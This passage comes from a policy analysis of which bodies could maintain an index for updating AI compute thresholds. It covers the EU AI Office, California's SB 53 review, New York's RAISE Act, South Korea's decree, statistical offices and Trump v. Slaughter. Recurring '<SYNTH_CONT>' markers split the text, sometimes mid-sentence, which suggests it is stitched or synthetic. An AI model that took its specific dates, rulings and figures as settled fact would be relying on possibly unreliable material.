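During negotiations on the AI Act in 2023, the European Parliament proposed making the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality. The final law put the Office inside the Commission. An independent body could have a director with a fixed term and a legal duty to publish on set dates. Unlike the Commission, it would not negotiate tariffs or run programmes for European AI companies, so a developer that lost an appeal would have less reason to distrust the figure. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, now asks for something more modest. He told Soares that the Commission must give the existing Office political backing, resources and expertise.

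One argument for keeping the Office inside the Commission is consistency. The recitals of the 2026 law note that the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models and already supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act. Keeping these powers together should prevent contradictory decisions about the same company. Christoph adds that central enforcement avoids the delays and uneven application of EU privacy law, which 27 national authorities enforce. That is a good argument against national regulators, but a single EU agency outside the Commission would avoid the same problem.

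The stronger objection to an agency is legal. Under the treaties, only the Commission can adopt a delegated act, so an independent agency could calculate the index but could not change the threshold in Article 51. EU judges have also limited how much discretion the Commission and legislature may give agencies, and choosing which ability to measure requires a good deal of discretion. An agency would also take time to set up. The anti-money-laundering authority that the Commission proposed in July 2021 began work four years later. A new agency would not solve the pay problem either, because most EU agencies use the Commission's salary scales.

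EU banking law offers a compromise. The European Banking Authority, an independent agency, drafts technical standards and sends them to the Commission, which normally has three months to decide whether to adopt them. If the Commission rejects or changes a draft, it must explain why to the agency. An amended AI Act could use the same procedure for the index, with a JRC team calculating the figure and members of the scientific panel checking it. If the law required them to publish the figure on the day they sent it to the Commission, the commissioners could still refuse to lower the threshold, but they would have to defend that decision with the figure already public.

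## Other possible custodians: state agencies, South Korea's institute and statistical offices

Several bodies outside the three main cases could do part of a custodian's work. A California department is already legally required to review a compute threshold every year, and South Korea's safety institute has a basis in statute. Statistical offices know little about AI models but have long experience publishing numbers that governments dislike.

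### California's yearly review

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer (one with revenue above $500 million) (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). The Legislature does not have to act on the recommendations.

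California has twice considered a stronger mandate. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition by regulation every year from the same date, according to the legislative database LegiPlex. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators replaced that power with the advisory report to satisfy opponents. The bill's sponsors had defended the power by citing *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group that Newsom convened after the veto. The group advised lawmakers to make sure that thresholds could adapt and that better measures could replace them.

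Efficiency gains were one reason for the review. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, linked the yearly report to the prospect of developers training riskier models with less than 10^26 FLOP. But the clause asks for a definition that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This makes the threshold relative to the frontier, as in the EU, so efficiency gains alone give the department little reason to lower it. The first review faces an awkward case, because some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

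The department must also consider how simple a definition is, whether a developer can tell before training that it is covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. An indexed threshold could meet the second criterion if the statute fixed its value on the day training starts. It would do poorly on simplicity and verification because outsiders cannot check the training figures behind the index.

California's text does specify which computation an index should count. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that keeps training an old model and sells it under a new name must therefore add the old computation to the new. The EU's explanatory text also counts computation used to generate artificial training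 data, which California's definition does not mention. The same model could therefore have a higher total under the EU's rules than under California's, and an index calculated for one law would not quite fit the other.

The department collected opinions through a web form that closed on 1 June 2026. It asked contributors to leave out confidential or proprietary information and said it might publish their responses under their names. This is a fair way to consult the public, but it cannot obtain the training figures of closed models. In August, more than four months before the deadline, the California Agency Reports register entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no report as filed.

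California's Department of Technology mainly approves and oversees the state's own computer projects, and it was not designed to review a compute threshold. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) estimates about $2 million a year for eight posts at the state's Department of Justice and $2.5 million to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but gives no cost for the review. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* expresses doubt that the Department of Technology can keep the threshold current. The law also has no safeguard against the governor influencing the department's report, although the governor appoints its director and can dismiss that person at will.

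The report also takes a long time to affect the law. If the Legislature acted on the first report in its 2027 session, an ordinary bill would take effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after the consultation closed. In that time, the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 5.7 at the threefold yearly rate and 17 at the sixfold rate. An urgency bill would be quicker but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

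Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. They also say the state must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. It has begun to do so by adopting standards for independent AI audits in September 2026, which the governor's office called the first in the country (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, 2026). Auditors who meet those standards could one day check a developer's computing records, if a law required it.

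### New York's new office

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day California's report is due. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, and it gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The office reports to the department's superintendent and may adopt the rules needed to implement the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office will also enforce some of the duties on large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

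The power to implement a statute does not normally include the power to change a number fixed in it. New York's courts have been strict about this. In 2014 the state's highest court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks because the health board had made a policy choice that belonged to the elected council. Unless the legislature expressly delegates the power to change the 10^26 figure, lowering it will take a new law. The office would have more freedom over how developers count their computation and what records they keep. Those rules matter to an index because any ambiguity in the count also affects the index.

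The Department of Financial Services is a more plausible custodian than California's technology department. It supervises banks and insurers, employs examiners who read company records, and enforces a detailed cybersecurity rule. It would still need to hire all its experts on model training, and the governor can remove its superintendent at will. It also charges companies for supervision, and the law firm Alston & Bird, writing before the March amendment, listed fees among the department's tasks under the RAISE Act. A compulsory fee is safer than a donation because a company cannot stop paying when it dislikes a result, but companies that fund a regulator still have a say in debates over its budget.

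### Federal action against the state laws

The state laws may not last long enough to need an index. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a single national framework with minimal burdens and directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes two other tactics, federal legislation and pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override one. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding the state laws will take a bipartisan deal.

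The Great American AI Act was one attempt at such a deal. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the Act's rules for frontier models closely followed those of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Act the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

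Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. It would set national standards for audits, transparency and incident reports so that companies avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A month later Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill, like others in this Congress, lapses on 3 January unless it becomes law first.

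A federal definition would affect California even if Congress left the state law standing, because the review clause requires the department to align with the federal definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. The greater risk for a state considering hiring two dozen specialists is that Congress could end their work with a single preemption clause.

### South Korea's decree and its institute

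South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lets the government set the compute threshold. The enforcement decree applies to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP in total, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Their operators must manage risks over the system's life and report to the science ministry on how they do so. These duties are separate from the rules on "high-impact" uses, which include student assessment, according to CSET's translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

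Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* sets out the order of the rules, from the Act down through the decree and ministry notices to non-binding guidelines. Because the threshold is in the decree, changing it requires a cabinet discussion and the president's signature but no vote in parliament. The ministry gave formal notice of the draft decree on 12 November 2025, and the president signed it on 21 January 2026, a date that Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026) confirms. Efficiency growing sixfold a year would increase by a factor of 1.4 in those ten weeks, and by a factor of at least 2.4 during the EU procedure.

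The Korean system's main advantage for an index is speed, but this is also a risk, because the president can lower the threshold in ten weeks and raise it just as quickly. The Act doesn't require any measurement before either change. The ministry based its choice of 10^26 largely on foreign rules, especially the American figure.

The government also seems to have had little data on which models met its threshold. In September 2025 it said that no model met it, although it expected some to do so soon, according to Asia Business Daily. Epoch AI had already estimated that Grok-3 met the threshold. The unit also causes confusion. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the figure as operations per second, which is a speed, but the decree sets a total number of operations. Reaching 10^26 operations every second would take about 100 billion H100 chips.

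The Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute, with plans to grow to about 30 people. According to the US International Trade Administration, the Act gives the institute a legal basis, which neither the US centre nor AISI has. Under the relevant article, the science minister "may" operate such an institute, with tasks including research on evaluation methods, standards and international cooperation. The article does not oblige the minister to keep the institute open, or give the institute a role in setting the 10^26 figure. The minister is also responsible for promoting the Korean AI industry.

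The ministry holds the power to demand data, and the penalties are weak. The maximum administrative fine under the Act is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large foreign developer could refuse to hand over its training records and easily afford the fine.

### How statistical offices protect their figures

Statistical offices publish figures, such as inflation and unemployment, that can embarrass the governments that employ their staff. Most of the rules that protect those figures would apply unchanged to a compute-threshold index.

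Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, is the most useful comparison for the AI Office because it too is a department of the European Commission. Under the EU's regulation on European statistics, Eurostat's director-general alone decides on statistical methods and on the content and timing of releases, and may not take instructions from EU institutions or governments. The commissioners appoint the director-general but cannot change the inflation rate that Eurostat publishes. If the legislature wrote a similar clause for the AI Office, the office could stay inside the Commission and still have one figure protected from political interference.

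An official who signs off on a figure can still be punished at home for political reasons. Andreas Georgiou, who ran Greece's statistical office from 2010, calculated the country's 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP, and Eurostat accepted the figure he sent. In 2017 a Greek court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for breach of duty because he had not first asked his office's board to approve the number. European statistical principles had required him to decide alone. A law that makes one official responsible for an index should also protect that official from prosecution for doing what the law requires.

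Britain's Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 created the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament instead of a minister and oversees the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Under the Authority's code of practice, professional statisticians decide the timing and content of releases and announce dates in advance. Ministers may see many departmental statistics up to 24 hours early, but the ONS stopped giving them early access to its own figures in 2017.

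The same Act shows that a statistic is harder to correct when payments depend on it. It requires the Authority to publish the Retail Prices Index (RPI) every month because payments on some government bonds are tied to it. Before changing the method, the Authority must ask the Bank of England whether the change would seriously harm holders of certain bonds. If the Bank thinks it would, the Chancellor can veto the change. Statisticians have known for years that the RPI overstates inflation, and in 2019 the Authority asked to bring it into line with a better index. The government refused consent, and the change will not take effect until February 2030. Developers just above a compute threshold would have the same reason as bondholders to demand a veto over the method, so Parliament would have to refuse to include one in the law.

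In the United States, a federal rule of October 2024 lets recognised statistical agencies choose their methods and release their figures without approval from their parent departments. They publish the main economic indicators on a preset schedule. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after a weak jobs report, and claimed without evidence that she had rigged the numbers. The next report came out on its scheduled date and was weaker still. Publication continued because career staff follow a routine that does not require the head's approval, whereas a similar dismissal could easily have stopped one of the US centre's voluntary reports.

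A funding lapse shut down the US government in autumn 2025 and prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting prices, so it never published a consumer price index for October. The Treasury needed one for its inflation-linked bonds, so it applied a fallback rule already in its regulations and extended the index at the average monthly rate of change over the previous twelve months. A statute for an efficiency index could copy that rule almost word for word.

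Statistical offices also protect the companies that supply their data. American law makes it a crime to disclose data collected under a statistical pledge of confidentiality, and generally forbids using the data for enforcement. These protections might make developers more candid, but a regulator could not use the records to prove that a company was over the threshold and would have to collect them again.

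Statistical offices avoid publishing a total that reveals one company's figure, and this rule would also interfere with the index itself. Suppose the index is the least computation any developer needed in the base year, 10^26 FLOP, divided by the least any developer needs now. If the published index is 10, every competitor knows that the most efficient developer used 10^25. The office could instead average the three most efficient developers. If they now need 10^25, 2 x 10^25 and 4 x 10^25, the geometric mean is 2 x 10^25. With a base-year average of 10^26, the index is 5 and the threshold is twice as high, so hiding the leading developer's figure would make the index rise more slowly.

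No statistical office has the mandate or the engineers for this work. The most likely American host is the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, which already surveys companies' research spending with the Census Bureau. It could easily add questions on training computation, but judging whether the answers were plausible, or whether a benchmark still measured anything, would take skills the office has never needed.

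### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves of American protection

American legislators who wanted an independent custodian would once have copied the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose members the president could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed two of them in March 2025 without claiming any of those grounds. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction violated the separation of powers. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who exercise it. The Court overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent that had protected such agencies.

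The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve's governors, upholding their protection from removal in a separate case the same day because of the bank's particular history. It also left open whether bodies that exercise no executive power can have such protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court holds that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for instance by issuing binding rules or suing in federal court.

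Publishing a statistic does neither of these things, so the ruling might not cover an office that only calculated the index. But *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) makes that doubtful if the index has automatic legal effect. In that case, the Court struck down a budget law that had the Comptroller General, whom only Congress could remove, calculate the spending cuts that the president had to make. The Court called this execution of the law because it required interpreting the statute and exercising judgment about the facts. A custodian that chooses benchmarks and slopes exercises at least as much judgment, and its result would determine which companies have duties.

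Congress could avoid the problem by having the custodian advise it and then voting on each new threshold. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes a passage in which the majority accepts that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. But the index would then no longer be automatic and would resemble California's yearly report, and Congress has been slow to pass any AI law.

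A lower-ranking official could sign the figure instead. The Court had twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of certain officials appointed by department heads, and *Slaughter* did not directly address such officials. But the Congressional Research Service thinks the reasoning in *Slaughter* puts those older rulings in doubt, so a legislature that relied on them would be taking a risk.

Procedural rules are safer, since the Court has never questioned general procedures that Congress sets for agencies. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorums and supermajority votes as ways to limit presidential control, but both would be harmful here. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump dismissed a member, and could not decide cases for months. If a custodian needed a quorum to publish, a president could freeze the threshold the same way. The law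 should instead fix the method and the date, and provide a default figure that applies if nobody signs.

*Slaughter* does not apply to state officials, because it interprets the president's powers. California's constitution gives the state's utilities commissioners six-year terms and lets only the Legislature remove them, by a two-thirds vote. The state could set up a custodian the same way, with more independence than Congress can now give a federal regulator. The custodian would still risk federal pre-emption.

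### Dividing the work

Because no single body passes all three tests, several proposals divide the job. In the simplest, a safety institute measures efficiency and a statistical office certifies the result. British MPs have reportedly called for a regulator separate from AISI. That regulator could do the certifying, but the UK Statistics Authority already does similar work. Its regulatory arm checks statistics that other departments produce and accredits those that meet the code. The 2007 Act's definition of official statistics covers figures from any government department, so there would be a good case for applying the code to a regular AISI index, although nobody has treated AISI's test results that way.

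The closest precedent with legal consequences is the EU's control of government deficits. National statistical offices calculate their countries' deficits and report them twice a year. Eurostat publishes the figures and can amend them or attach a formal reservation. The Council can open proceedings against a country whose deficit is too large.

That precedent also raises the strongest objection, that a certifier who cannot inspect the underlying records may approve a false number. In 2005 the Commission asked for stronger powers for Eurostat to examine governments' accounts, and the member states refused. Greece's reported 2009 deficit was then revised from under 4% of GDP to 15.4% within about a year, and the governments granted the powers in 2010. Eurostat had a detailed manual for classifying public spending, but there is no agreed method for measuring algorithmic efficiency. A statistical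 office could therefore confirm that the institute had followed its own procedure without knowing whether the procedure was sound.

A second proposal would pool measurement among the safety institutes. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU and South Korea, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which sounds closer to a custodian's work. In the network's first joint exercise, the kind of cross-checking an index would need, several institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, and found that seemingly minor differences in method, and even the choice of cloud provider, could affect the results.

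Pooling can also limit political interference. Suppose five institutes estimate yearly efficiency gains of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the government of the country with the highest estimate makes its institute report 1 instead. How much this distorts the combined figure depends on how the network combines the estimates.

| Method | Yearly gain before interference | Yearly gain after | Threshold after two years, before (FLOP) | Threshold after two years, after (FLOP) |
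|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 4.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 x 10^24 | 9.5 x 10^24 |
| Median | 5 | 4 | 4.0 x 10^24 | 6.3 x 10^24 |

With the median, one dishonest member cannot push the gain below 4, however low a number it reports. It does not help if all five institutes rely on the same benchmarks or the same mistaken estimate of a training run.

Physicists already pool measurements in this way. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures, near Paris, calculates the world's official time from several hundred atomic clocks in national laboratories, including NIST's, and each month publishes how far each laboratory was from the common result. But companies have no stake in whether a clock runs slow, whereas AI developers could benefit from a low compute figure. The network of AI safety institutes also has no treaty and cannot compel anyone, and the US centre's tasks include opposing foreign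 regulation that it considers burdensome. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, would therefore have little reason to supply a figure that the EU could use against them. Other institutes could proceed without it, but they would lose the member whose companies hold most of the data.

The third proposal is for an official body to adopt figures from private evaluators such as METR or Epoch AI. These evaluators already have some of the right people and work fast. METR analysed OpenAI's loss record within two days. American law permits the arrangement. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a system in which a private non-profit projects the cost of telephone subsidies each quarter and the Federal Communications Commission uses the projection to set what companies pay. The Court relied on the fact that the Commission kept the final decision.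 An agency adopting a private efficiency figure would likewise have to be able to reject it, which would give officials a chance to interfere.

Governments have had trouble relying on private ratings before. American regulators wrote commercial credit ratings into their rules on how much capital financial firms must hold, and the rating agencies earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. After the agencies overrated mortgage bonds before the 2008 crisis, Congress ordered regulators to remove the ratings from their rules. AI evaluators also have ties to industry, though weaker ones. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard mathematics problems, and Epoch later conceded that it should have disclosed this sooner.

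The most serious objection is that private evaluators see confidential data only when companies let them. Epoch has to estimate most closed models' training computation from outside, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence it had shown METR. If an index depended on that access, a developer that disliked the next figure could withdraw it, and the official body would have nothing to adopt. A statute could require developers to admit an evaluator that the government chooses, but the evaluator would need the same rules on appointment, funding and publication as a public office.
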